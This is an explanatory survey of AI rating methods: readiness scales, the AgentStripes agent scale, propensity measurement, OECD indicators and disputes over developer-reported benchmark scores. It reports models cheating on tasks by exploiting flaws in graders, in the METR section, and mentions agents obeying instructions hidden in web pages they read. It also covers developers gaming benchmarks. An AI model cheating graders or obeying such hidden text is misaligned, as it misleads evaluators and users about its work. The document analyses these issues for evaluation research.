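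The test provides little evidence about the chief, which confirmed the panel's level in every case the researchers audited. It also can't show whether the levels are correct, since no human expert rated the theses. The claim that a 7 is inflated rests on the reasonable assumption that student projects rarely end in a field pilot. Although the judges worked separately, they were all copies of one model and may share its errors. Vasquez and colleagues cite an earlier assistant that Betancourt and colleagues built from language models they had trained on readiness data. Betancourt's team compared its ratings with those of experts and found that they matched exactly on four of eight prototypes and were within one level on three more.

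### How to treat what a description leaves out

RAIL treats missing information as neutral, so the blight company benefits from leaving out the sentence about the farmers' consent. The omission raises the legal cap from 4 to 9 and the app's level from 4 to 7. The program also treats an unreadable answer from any of the six judges as showing no gap, so technical faults favour the rated party too.

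The rule does solve a problem seen in the early trials, where single models tended to invent gaps wherever a description omitted something. If every omission led to a cap of 4, nearly all short descriptions would be rated 4 or below, and the ratings would be uninformative.

The harm this rule does depends on who wrote the description. A student writing a thesis gains little by hiding a weakness in the data, but a company that wants a contract gains a lot, and once it knows the rule, it can raise its level by deleting a sentence. The rule is therefore tolerable for a survey of published research but poor for purchasing.

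The scale treats missing information inconsistently. In a regulated field, a company that doesn't mention official approval can be rated no higher than 7. The designers could similarly count an omission about data rights against any project that claims level 7 or above, since a company already running a pilot should know whether it may use its data. They could also report a range, so that the blight app with the missing sentence would be rated "4 to 7, data rights unknown" and the buyer would know to ask for the farmers' contracts.

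### Rating the evidence separately

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, in a loop until it finishes a task. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a scale for such agents that does report ranges. The scale places a single released version of an agent on one of eight levels, from zero to seven stripes. All five authors are affiliated with Algen.AI, a company in Bengaluru, and declare no competing interests.

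The scale covers 40 "capabilities", a word that here means features of how developers have built the agent. One is that a run can't go on forever. Others are that actions with real effects wait for a person's approval, and that nobody has left passwords in the published code. Each feature gets a rating from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). A separate evidence level records how the rater knows:

| Evidence level | Source | Credit |
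|---|---|---|
| E0 | Rater could not assess it | 0 |
| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 |
| E3 | The developer's own runs, after integrity checks | 0.85 |
| E4 | A published set of tests that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| E5a | Runs in the assessor's own test environment | 1.00 |
| E5b | Tests by a party independent of both developer and assessor | 1.00 |

The Pentagon's confidence grades for cybersecurity scores also rate the evidence separately from the score. In AgentStripes, however, weak evidence can lower the level itself in two ways.

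The first way is through a score from 0 to 100. Each feature's result is its rating divided by 3, multiplied by the credit for its evidence. The score is the average of these results, with features that guard against serious harm counting three times as much as minor ones. Every 12.5 points earns a stripe. A feature with weaker evidence can still score higher. A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation earns 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, slightly more than an adequate one that the rater found in the code, at 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47. A developer could therefore gain points by describing safeguards that don't exist.

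The second way is through three gates, which cap an agent's stripes however high its score. The basics gate keeps it at zero stripes unless its purpose and tools are documented, other people can run it and its published code contains no passwords. The safety gate caps it at one stripe if any of six safeguards is less than adequate. The safeguards include limits on how long it can run, approval for actions with real effects, and isolation of any code it writes and executes. The demonstration gate caps it at two stripes until somebody has shown the main safety behaviours in actual runs. The developer's own runs can take it to four stripes, tests that others can rerun or that the assessor carries out can take it to six, and the seventh requires independent testing.

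The final level is the lowest of those set by the score and the three gates. In a worked example from Naik and colleagues, an invented agent scores 51.25 points, enough for four stripes, but gets two because all the evidence for its safety behaviours comes from reading code.

To show that an agent doesn't obey instructions hidden in the web pages or emails it reads, testers need at least 20 attacks from a published collection, held back from the developer. They repeat each attack at least five times, and the agent fails if a single hidden instruction leads to an action with real consequences. By the arithmetic used for propensities, 100 clean runs could easily miss a fault that appears once in a thousand runs, but they are much better evidence than a description in a manual.

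### Thirty agents, rated from their code

Naik and colleagues applied the scale to 30 public Python agent projects without running any of the agents. Fixed tools scanned the code for facts such as exposed passwords, and three language-model judges, nearly all of them Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, rated each feature from a selection of the project's files. The judges had to support their ratings with quotations, and software checked that the quoted text existed. Judges were supposed to abstain if a feature might have been in a file they hadn't seen.

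Since nobody ran the agents, none could get more than two stripes. Eighteen projects received a level, 17 at one stripe and one at two. The other 12 stayed undecided, nine between zero and one stripe and three between one and two. The method caused both the two-stripe ceiling and the undecided cases, so these results don't show that public agents are badly made. Whenever the judges failed to rate a feature that a gate depended on, the material they needed was in the project but missing from the selected files. In three cases the selection had cut off the project's introductory file before the part that the judges needed.

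The judges also found weaknesses unrelated to missing files. Sixteen projects fell short on isolating the code that the agent writes, and 15 on controlling actions with real effects. Seven of the 30 projects were frameworks, which other developers use to build their own agents, and six of those failed the safety gate. For three of the six, the only shortfall was a safeguard that is included but off by default. Whether such a framework should get credit for the safeguard depends on what the rating is for. A developer choosing a framework can switch the safeguard on, but many users will run the software with its default settings.

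Naik and colleagues then tested whether the levels could be reproduced. None of the other agent maturity and readiness models they examined had reported such a test. When a new panel judged the same files, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. When they compared pairs of panels on 22 projects for which the selection of files had mostly changed, only 11 levels matched. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.79 in the first comparison and 0.09 in the second.

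The ratings of individual features were far more stable than the levels. When both panels rated a feature, they usually gave it the same number, even if the files had changed. If one panel saw the relevant file and the other abstained, the comparison of ratings excluded that feature, but the abstention could still leave a gate undecided and change the overall level. Testing language-model judges only by showing them the same evidence twice will miss this problem. The person who selects the files can influence the level more than the judges do, and a developer who prepares its own file for an assessor is in that position.

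The levels also depend heavily on the thresholds. When Naik and colleagues randomly varied the credits, weights and width of a stripe 2,000 times, no more than one project changed level in any trial. Relaxing the safety gate by a single rating point, however, changed the levels of 13 of the 30 projects. Requiring more than documentation to pass the gates, except for the statement of the agent's purpose, changed 12. Naik and colleagues chose these thresholds using their own judgement, without consulting outside experts.

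They also changed the rules after seeing the results. At first, gates ignored features that the judges couldn't rate, and 26 of the 30 projects received one stripe and four received two. Under the new rule, an undecided project is listed at the bottom of its range, which puts nine projects at zero stripes, 20 at one and one at two. The new rule is more cautious, and they report both sets of results. But they haven't yet tested the final rules on projects that weren't used to develop them.

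The levels are not yet validated. Nobody has tested whether agents with more stripes fail less often, and no human has rated the same projects for comparison. The software confirmed that 99 percent of the judges' quotations exist, but nobody has checked whether they support the ratings. Naik and colleagues propose a study with independent raters and real failure tests, and they advise against using the levels for certification, rankings or decisions to deploy an agent. The list of features is the most useful part for now, because a developer can work through it without relying on the stripes.

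### Products rated from their documentation

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) rates how far a product acts on its own initiative, which is closer to a propensity than to readiness. The scale runs from 0 (inert) to 5 (sets its own goals) in seven areas, such as memory, social behaviour and goal formation. Each area gets one rating for when somebody is using the product and another for when it is idle.

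To reach level 4 while idle, a product must still do something without any prompts, schedules or outside events. A program that posts a message every morning because a user set a timer does not qualify.

Presgraves, an independent researcher, rated six products. He scored five, including ChatGPT, Apple's Siri and the coding agent Claude Code, from public documentation, published or reported instructions to the model, and the products' observed behaviour. He calls these scores provisional. The sixth is Airi, a companion program that he developed and had used for about eleven months. Airi came first, averaging 3.71 in use and 3.86 when idle. The runner-up, an agent called Hermes, averaged 2.43 and 1.86.

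Presgraves discloses the conflict of interest. A less obvious problem is that he had much more evidence for Airi than for the other five products. Under his rules, a product gets the highest level that the available evidence supports, so anything its maker doesn't document counts against it. RAIL's rule is the opposite. Perhaps only Airi acts without a trigger, but a gap would also appear if a rater watched one product for eleven months and mostly read about the others.

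Airi's idle score also depends on a disputed judgement. The program runs on a timer, which would normally limit it to level 2. Presgraves argues that the timer only gives the program time to run, while its internal state determines what it does. He accepts that a rater who rejects this distinction would cap the affected ratings at 2. If all six of Airi's idle ratings of 4 dropped to 2, its idle average would fall from 3.86 to 2.14, only slightly above Hermes's.

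AgentStripes would label most of the evidence for the five provisional scores E1, the same label it would give a developer's claim in a manual. Presgraves attaches a similar label to each assessment, but it doesn't affect the score. He has published the scoring rules and his assessments and invites others to rate the products again, which would show whether Airi still leads.

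## Measuring capability and propensity on a numbered scale

Raters who work from documents or code judge what a developer has written down. Researchers can also calculate a level from test results by grading the questions for difficulty and then finding the point on that scale where the model starts to fail. A percentage of correct answers wouldn't work as the level because it depends on how hard the questions were. The same model may score 90 percent on one mathematics test and 13 percent on another.

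### Grading the questions before the model

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics for grading the demands of a question. Each rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The other two grade how unusual a question is and how long it takes to answer.

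Ordinary scores depend on how long and how unusual the questions are, as well as on the model's ability. Ten simple sums marked as a single question are harder to get right than one sum, but they don't require more advanced arithmetic. A common question may be easy only because the model saw it in training.

Zhou and colleagues applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 published benchmarks. This took 289,944 gradings, too many to pay people for, so OpenAI's GPT-4o did them. The researchers then gave the questions to AI models and plotted each model's success rate against the demand.

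One of their examples measures the natural science knowledge of Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta. They kept only the roughly 3,800 questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand for natural science. The model's success rate fell as that demand rose. Its ability is the demand at which the fitted curve reaches 50 percent, which was 4.3. A model with an ability of 4.3 therefore still gets many level 4 questions wrong.

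The model answered 62 percent of the selected questions correctly. If someone copied the level 5 questions into the test 500 times, the model's score would drop below 40 percent, but its success rate at each level and its ability of 4.3 would stay the same. A developer who chooses the mix of questions can therefore change the percentage much more easily than the ability.

The selection doesn't isolate natural science completely, because another demand can be equally high. A chemistry question at level 4 may also need level 4 reasoning, so a model that fails it may still know the chemistry.

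### The formula for ability

The curve comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for human tests. In its two-parameter logistic model, the probability of success is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here P is the probability that the system answers a question correctly, θ (theta) is the system's ability, and b is the question's difficulty. The slope a, which is always positive, sets how sharply P falls as questions get harder. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and e is a constant, about 2.718.

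Llama has an ability of 4.3. If we assume a slope of 1 for illustration, its probability of success is σ(1.3), or about 0.79, on a question of difficulty 3, and σ(−0.7), or about 0.33, on a question of difficulty 5. When the difficulty equals the ability, the probability is exactly 0.5.

Testers traditionally estimate question difficulty and test-taker ability together, from the answers of many test-takers. This works for people because one year's students are much like the next year's. But the population of AI models changes every few months, and each new batch can shift the estimates for all the older ones. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by taking the difficulty from the rubrics, so a model's estimated ability depends only on its own answers.

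### What the demand levels explain and predict

The version of the work that appeared in *Nature*, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, uses the scales to explain why one model does so differently on tests that all claim to measure reasoning. The model is a small one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with abilities of 4.5 in quantitative, 4.3 in logical and 4.2 in inductive reasoning:

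| Benchmark | Accuracy | Demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | About 2, 1 and 0 on the three kinds of reasoning |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Less reasoning than the hard version |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Around 4, and sometimes 5, for reasoning |

The researchers also tested predictions, because known results are easy to explain. For each of 15 models, they trained a statistical classifier to predict from a question's demands whether the model would answer it correctly. They scored each classifier by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen question the model got right above a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

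The classifier averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds of questions, 0.81 on tasks left out of its training and 0.75 on whole benchmarks left out. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the question text did about as well on familiar questions, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and further on new benchmarks. The demand levels therefore capture something that carries over to new tests, although the classifier still makes many errors at 0.75.

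An auditor can also use the scales to check what a benchmark measures. Zhou and colleagues asked whether each of the 20 benchmarks covered a good range of the abilities it claimed to test and made only low demands on other abilities. None met both criteria. One set of civil service questions was supposed to test logical reasoning, but the questions differed mostly in how much knowledge of applied and social science they required.

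The scale has no upper limit, but the battery contains very few good questions above level 5. To fit the curves, the researchers added an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and gave it half the total weight. The estimated ability of a model that still succeeds on most level 5 questions depends heavily on that point. OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, answered 84 percent of the battery correctly, so the levels of stronger models won't mean much without harder questions.

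### When too much and too little both cause failure

A curve that only rises suits an ability but not a propensity, because a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the $30 gamble is the best choice. A reckless model takes the $500 gamble, and an overcautious one takes the $10. On a scale from −3 (extreme risk-seeking) to +3 (extreme risk aversion), the models that tend to choose well lie between about −3 and 1.

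Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each question an interval like this, with a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u. They then multiply two logistic curves, one that rises at the lower limit and one that falls at the upper:

σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)).

Here θ is the model's propensity. For an interval from −1 to +1 and a slope of 1, a model in the middle would succeed only 53 percent of the time, since σ(1)² is about 0.53. That is too low, because a model at the right level should usually succeed even when the interval is narrow. A narrow interval should mean only that few levels of the propensity lead to the right answer.

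Suppose a model has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot holds $101, even a slight preference for red could make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly. An unbiased model should get both questions right.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore make two adjustments. Writing r for half the width of the interval, so that r = (b_u − b_l)/2, they replace the slope a with

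a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1.

This makes the curve steeper for narrow intervals and leaves it almost unchanged for very wide ones. They then normalise the curve, dividing it by its height at the midpoint so that its peak is exactly 1:

P = σ(a′(θ − b_l)) · σ(a′(b_u − θ)) / [σ(a′r)]².

For the interval from −1 to +1 with slope 1, r is 1 and a′ is e, or about 2.718. The divisor is σ(2.718)², or about 0.880. At a propensity of 1, the formula gives σ(5.437) · σ(0) / 0.880, which is 0.996 × 0.5 / 0.880, or about 0.57. The same steps give the other values:

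| Propensity θ | Simple product | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

The values at −1 and −2 match those at 1 and 2. Ideally, the probability at each limit would be 0.50, as it is for ability when the difficulty equals the ability. With slope 1, the furthest this probability gets from 0.50 is 0.57, whatever the width of the interval. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve approaches 1 and the formula reduces to the one for ability.

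A model's estimated propensity is the θ that makes its pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. A model that succeeds on a question with an interval from −3 to +2, but fails on one from −3 to 0, probably lies between 0 and 2. More questions narrow that range. In a simulation with a true value of −1.5, this method gave −1.51, whereas choosing the point where the intervals had the highest success rate gave −1.09.

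### Steering twelve models

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried this on four propensities, including ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. They used about 350 multiple-choice questions for each propensity, easy enough that a wrong answer should come from a bias rather than a lack of ability. GPT-4.1 set the intervals. The twelve models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and ten models from six openly available families, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

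Each model answered without special instructions and then under seven different prompts. The prompts ranged from an absolute preference for one end of the scale (−3) to an absolute preference for the other (+3). The researchers then calculated the correlation between the level they had asked for and the level they measured:

| Propensity, with its positive end | Levels without a prompt | Models with a correlation of at least 0.9 |
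|---|---|---|
| Colour bias (prefers red to blue) | −0.76 to 1.28 | 12 of 12 |
| Risk aversion (avoids risk) | −2.79 to 1.10 | 11 of 12 |
| Extraversion (seeks company) | −0.94 to 0.64 | 4 of 12 |
| Ultracrepidarianism (answers regardless) | −0.71 to 0.64 | 10 of 12 |

The method usually detected the change, except for extraversion, where one of Nvidia's Nemotron models had a correlation of only 0.12. We can't tell from the correlation alone whether that model resisted the prompts or the questions are bad at measuring extraversion.

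Some of the individual levels are also less reliable than they look. Without a prompt, GPT-4o scored −1.34 for risk aversion, with a standard error of only 0.02. But the fitted curve explained essentially none of its answers, with a measure of fit of −0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The small standard error therefore doesn't make this a precise finding that GPT-4o likes risk. When prompted to be as reluctant as possible to answer beyond its knowledge, o1 had an estimate of −13.68, give or take 393. A published propensity level should come with its measure of fit as well as its margin of error.

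The way the researchers steered the models also limits what the high correlations show. To produce strong risk aversion, they told the model to take the safe option unless the risky one had a massive advantage, such as more than twice the expected value. The measured level of a model that follows this instruction will change, which is a useful check that the scale responds to a known difference in behaviour. But a tendency acquired in training comes without a written rule, and it may appear only on certain topics or during long tasks with real tools, and never in a multiple-choice test.

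An auditor mostly cares about the levels that models show without a prompt, and the steering experiment provides the least support for measurements of those levels. One way to test these measurements would be to train copies of a model to be more or less cautious and check whether the scale ranks them correctly.

### Do propensities improve predictions?

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether grading questions for propensity helps to predict a model's mistakes. They took 360 questions about written passages, half of which the passage didn't answer. A model that tends to answer regardless would invent something for these. The researchers prompted models to levels −2, 0 and +2 of ultracrepidarianism and trained classifiers to predict their successes. These are the average AUROC values:

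| Information about each question | Level −2 | Level 0 | Level +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 capability demands | 0.686 | 0.673 | 0.670 |
| Capability demands and ultracrepidarianism | 0.703 | 0.689 | 0.689 |
| Capability demands and all four propensities | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.689 |

The researchers then used six existing benchmarks not designed to measure propensities, including questions from the SAT and the law school admission test, and found only small gains. When the classifier had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, adding propensities improved its AUROC by 0.0015, which could easily be chance. When it had to predict results on a benchmark left out of its training, the gain was 0.019. In that case AUROC improved for 10 of the 12 models, and a result this strong would be unlikely if propensities added nothing (p = 0.007).

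The gain on unfamiliar benchmarks matters more, because buyers want to know how a model will do on work that nobody has tested yet. But the classifiers used the propensity demands of each question, not the level measured for the model, so the experiment shows that grading the questions helps but doesn't directly show that a model's level on one test carries over to another. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also say that combining capabilities and propensities is better than using either alone, but they gave every classifier the capability demands, so they didn't test propensities alone.

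### A battery of 28 propensities

In October 2026, an overlapping team extended the method to 28 propensities in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026). The battery covers two propensities linked to survival, such as risk aversion; four needs, such as the need for power; the five traits of a standard model of human personality; seven tendencies in dealing with others, such as cooperativeness and narcissism; and ten values, such as tradition and security.

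Specialists in AI, psychology and behavioural science wrote the rubrics and checked one another's work. In one example from the cooperativeness rubric, an agent has to process a large dataset. It can finish in an hour on a computing cluster shared with other agents, or work alone for five hours, miss the client's deadline and lose a $500 fee. A mild preference for independence is enough to make an agent choose to work alone. At the extreme end of the scale, an agent would refuse to share electricity with a neighbouring grid even if refusing destroyed its own grid.

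GPT-4o then wrote 8,376 questions in high-risk settings such as financial advice and cybersecurity. Each question has one option that serves the stated goal, one that reflects the bias and one that is wrong for some other reason. The number of questions ranges from 48 for conformity to 420 for each of 14 other propensities.

Each question targets the boundary between two neighbouring levels and is assigned one of six intervals, each of which extends to one end of the scale or the other. No single question therefore penalises both too much and too little of a tendency, so a tester has to combine questions of both kinds to locate a model on the scale.

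Romero and colleagues checked the questions by having a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, read each question with its rubric and set the interval without seeing the intended interval. Both limits matched exactly for 30.5 percent of the questions and were within one level for 83.2 percent. Exact agreement ranged from 6 percent for psychopathy to 62 percent for cooperativeness.

The 83 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because a grader who ignored the questions and always answered "−2 to +2" would be within one level 67 percent of the time. The six intended intervals are equally common, and that answer is within one level of four of them. But GPT-5.1 did use the questions, since it came within one level on 72 percent of those with an intended interval of −3 to 0 and 62.5 percent of those with 0 to +3. The fixed answer would always miss these two intervals, which are the shortest.

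Part of the disagreement may come from the wording of the rubrics. For several levels of cooperativeness, the rubric says both that an agent with that much bias fails the task and that an agent behaving this way would still solve it, so a grader could reasonably set the limit one level higher or lower.

Even perfect agreement would show only that two models from one company apply the rubrics the same way. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent correct answers, since they used the same rubrics to create and grade the questions. They haven't yet used the battery to measure any AI system.

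The evidence for GPT-4o as a grader of capability demands is better. Zhou and colleagues had five people grade a sample of questions and settle on a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models under test, and its results were the easiest to predict. This is probably not because it graded the questions, since its results were also the easiest to predict for the two classifiers that didn't use its gradings. The propensity battery needs a similar comparison with people, especially for traits such as psychopathy, where GPT-5.1 rarely recovered the intended interval.

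### The OECD's levels from expert judgement

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises on policy, wanted levels that policymakers could understand without reading test results. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which cover nine domains, including language, creativity, vision and robotics. Each domain has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as keyword search, and level 5 covers everything humans can do in that domain.

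A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts helped to develop the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. They used formal tests where these existed, as well as competitions and studies of individual systems. Where the evidence ran out, the experts used their judgement. The OECD reached these ratings, among others:

| Domain | System | Level |
|---|---|---|
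| Language | The most advanced language models | About 3 |
| Language | Apple's Siri | 2 |
| Social interaction | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 2 |
| Social interaction | Sony's robot dog AIBO | 2 |
| Problem solving | Language models | 3 for understanding everyday wording, about 1 for the kinds of problem they can handle |
| Creativity | Recent generative models | Up to 3 |

Expert judgement lets the OECD cover domains that have hardly any tests. A scale based only on existing benchmarks would provide a lot of information about mathematics and very little about social interaction. Human abilities also change slowly, so the levels should keep their meaning while AI improves.

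An outsider can't recalculate the OECD's levels. ChatGPT and AIBO share level 2 in social interaction for nearly opposite reasons. ChatGPT remembers conversations well but has no body, while AIBO has a body but is worse at solving social problems. A panel that gave more weight to having a body might rank them differently. The creativity rating is also hard to follow. The OECD puts recent generative models at up to level 3 because their output can be surprising, but notes that most generative systems struggle to produce surprising output.

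The OECD describes the evidence for each domain, but a level based on thousands of language tests looks the same as one based on a few examples. An evidence level next to each number would fix this. The OECD calls the indicators a beta version and planned to fill the gaps with a regular expert survey and new tests. It finalised the ratings above in November 2024, so they provide little information about the systems of late 2026.

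A level on the OECD scales also means something different from a level on the demand scales of Zhou and colleagues. To reach level 4 on an OECD scale, AI has to perform robustly and reliably up to that level, whereas a model with an ability of 4 on a demand scale fails half of the questions at level 4. A buyer who sees "level 4" on both scales could badly overestimate the model rated on the demand scale.

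### Choosing an acceptable level

The 50 percent point is a convention, and users often need a higher success rate. With the same ability of 4.3 and slope of 1, the model would succeed 90 percent of the time only on questions with a demand of 2.1 or less. For 99 percent, the demand would have to be −0.3 or less, which is below the bottom of the scale, so the model wouldn't be reliable enough even for the easiest questions. With a slope of 2, it would reach 99 percent at a demand of 2.0, so a buyer needs to know the slope as well as the ability.

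When the ability is dangerous, even a low success rate can be too high. At a demand of 6, well above its measured ability, the same model with slope 1 would still succeed about 15 percent of the time. If the attempts are independent, an attacker using it against 20 targets at that level would have about a 97 percent chance of breaking into at least one.

Scoring propensity questions requires a judgment about which answers are right. The risk questions treat the option with the highest average payoff as correct, but a pension fund may want its adviser to give up some return for safety. For that fund, a model at 0 might be too bold and one at +1 about right, while a company looking for unusual research ideas might want a bolder model. The intervals show which levels succeed on a given question, but the user still has to decide which questions resemble the job.

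A single level can also hide large swings in behavior. A model that is reckless in half of all situations and timid in the rest might be rated near 0, although a poor fit could reveal this. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that each model might need a second number. An auditor needs a rate instead of a level for conduct that is unacceptable even once, such as an agent attacking a system it was told to leave alone.

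## Benchmark scores reported by developers and rerun by others

Most people learn what a new model can do from a table of benchmark scores its developer publishes at launch. An outsider can check a score by running the model on the same benchmark, but a different result doesn't prove the developer exaggerated. The outsider may have tested another version of the model, allowed it less reasoning time, or run into technical faults.

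### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of several hundred original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours to solve. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25 percent of them. Fortune (2025) reported figures from Epoch AI, the research institute that created the test, showing that models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini solved less than 2 percent. OpenAI released o3 the following April. On 18 April Epoch AI published its own result, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* put at about 10 percent.

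OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs tests of abstract reasoning and had tried both versions, that the o3 it released to customers was a different model from the one it had announced. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model was tuned for chat and had less computing power available for each answer. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the December preview scored 76 percent with limited computing power and 88 percent without the limits. The released model scored 41 percent at its low setting and 53 percent at medium.

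Computing power may explain much of the FrontierMath gap, even if both tests used the same model. Dataconomy (2025) reported that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said o3 passed 25 percent in "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI also published a lower score for o3, which Epoch AI noted matched the 10 percent from its own run, but the higher score became the headline figure.

Epoch AI's documentation of the test, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, gives two more possible causes. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, and it may have tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. A score of 25 percent on the earlier set is 45 correct answers. If all 180 problems stayed in the larger set and o3 failed every added one, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5 percent. Something other than the choice of problems must account for the rest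 of the fall to 10 percent. Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's run and doesn't estimate how much of the gap came from the model, the computing power or the harness.

A smaller model, o3-mini, showed a similar gap. OpenAI reported a score of 32 percent when the model could run Python code, while Epoch AI's run gave 11 percent. The essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* discusses OpenAI's figure. The two gaps suggest that OpenAI's way of running the test affected the scores a lot, though Epoch AI couldn't see enough of OpenAI's methods to confirm it.

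Critics also objected to OpenAI's role in creating the test. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It also had the solutions, except those to a 50-problem holdout set that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about it. OpenAI had only verbally agreed not to train its models on the material, according to The Decoder.

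### The Llama 4 that Meta submitted

Visitors to the ranking site LMArena see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models by these votes. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high position for its new model, Llama 4 Maverick. But Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation and released a different version to developers. The released version placed far lower when LMArena ranked it.

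This gap is easier to explain than o3's. People voted on both versions in the same way and under the same rules, so the difference came mainly from the model. A friendlier, more talkative answer can win votes without being more accurate, and a developer can train a model to give such answers. Although the votes were real, a developer could learn little from them about the model that was available to download.

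The problem may have gone beyond one ranking. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes an interview with Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to LeCun, the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Each score reported this way can be accurate even though no single model achieved them all.

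### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI rated Critical for cyberattack, on its ARC-AGI-3 test. The test is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The model scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own context management.

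A model's context is the text it can read when choosing its next move. In a long game the record of earlier moves keeps growing, so parts of it have to be shortened or dropped. If the harness drops the move that revealed what a red tile does, the model may have to rediscover the tile's effect. The standard harness manages context the same way for every company's model, while the other harness uses methods that each provider built for its own models.

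Astra scored 62.7 percent when it played under the same conditions as other models, and 99.9 percent when it played with OpenAI's software. Both scores are accurate, but the first is the right one for comparing Astra with a rival. The second is closer to the performance a customer gets if the product includes that software.

Either score can still be used to support a false claim. A developer that compares its 99.9 percent with a competitor's score on the standard harness makes its own model look further ahead than the evidence shows. A reader who takes 62.7 percent as the limit of what Astra can do underestimates the model. An auditor would also want to know whether OpenAI built its context management for general use or with this test in mind. If the method works only on small games, the 99.9 percent score is weak evidence of how well Astra does other work.

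### An outside measurer also makes choices

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR reported three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and over 270 hours.

A model cheats when it gets credit for a task without doing it, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that marks the answers. A tester can count such a run as a failure, leave it out or count it as a success. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. These are its success rates:

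| Treatment of cheating | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Left out | 40 of 70 | 57% |
| Counts as success | 70 of 100 | 70% |

The horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 percent. The same 100 runs therefore give a horizon shorter than this task length if cheating counts as failure, and longer otherwise.

Each way of scoring runs in which a model cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly but took a shortcut. Leaving them out overstates the ability of a model that cheats mostly on tasks it can't do, because it removes likely failures from the count. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Very long horizon estimates, such as 270 hours, have another weakness because they usually rely on extending the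 fitted curve well past the longest tasks in the test.

A tester who picks the rule after seeing the results can make the model look weak or strong without changing any data. Even a tester with no stake in the outcome can do this, because one of the numbers may seem more plausible. Fixing the rule in advance prevents this. Publishing all the results, as METR did, at least lets readers see how much they depend on the rule.

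In November 2025, Epoch AI also gave models ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on FrontierMath, because they increasingly hit the old limit. It then reran a selection of recent strong models. An older score may partly reflect the old limit if the model ran out of tokens.

Technical faults can lower an outsider's result too. When Epoch AI ran xAI's Grok 4 on FrontierMath's 48 hardest private problems in July 2025, connection faults affected eight problems, which Epoch AI generally had to mark as wrong. Grok 4 scored 2 percent, or one correct answer. If it had also solved all eight affected problems, it would have scored 19 percent. A higher score reported by the developer would therefore not necessarily have been an exaggeration.

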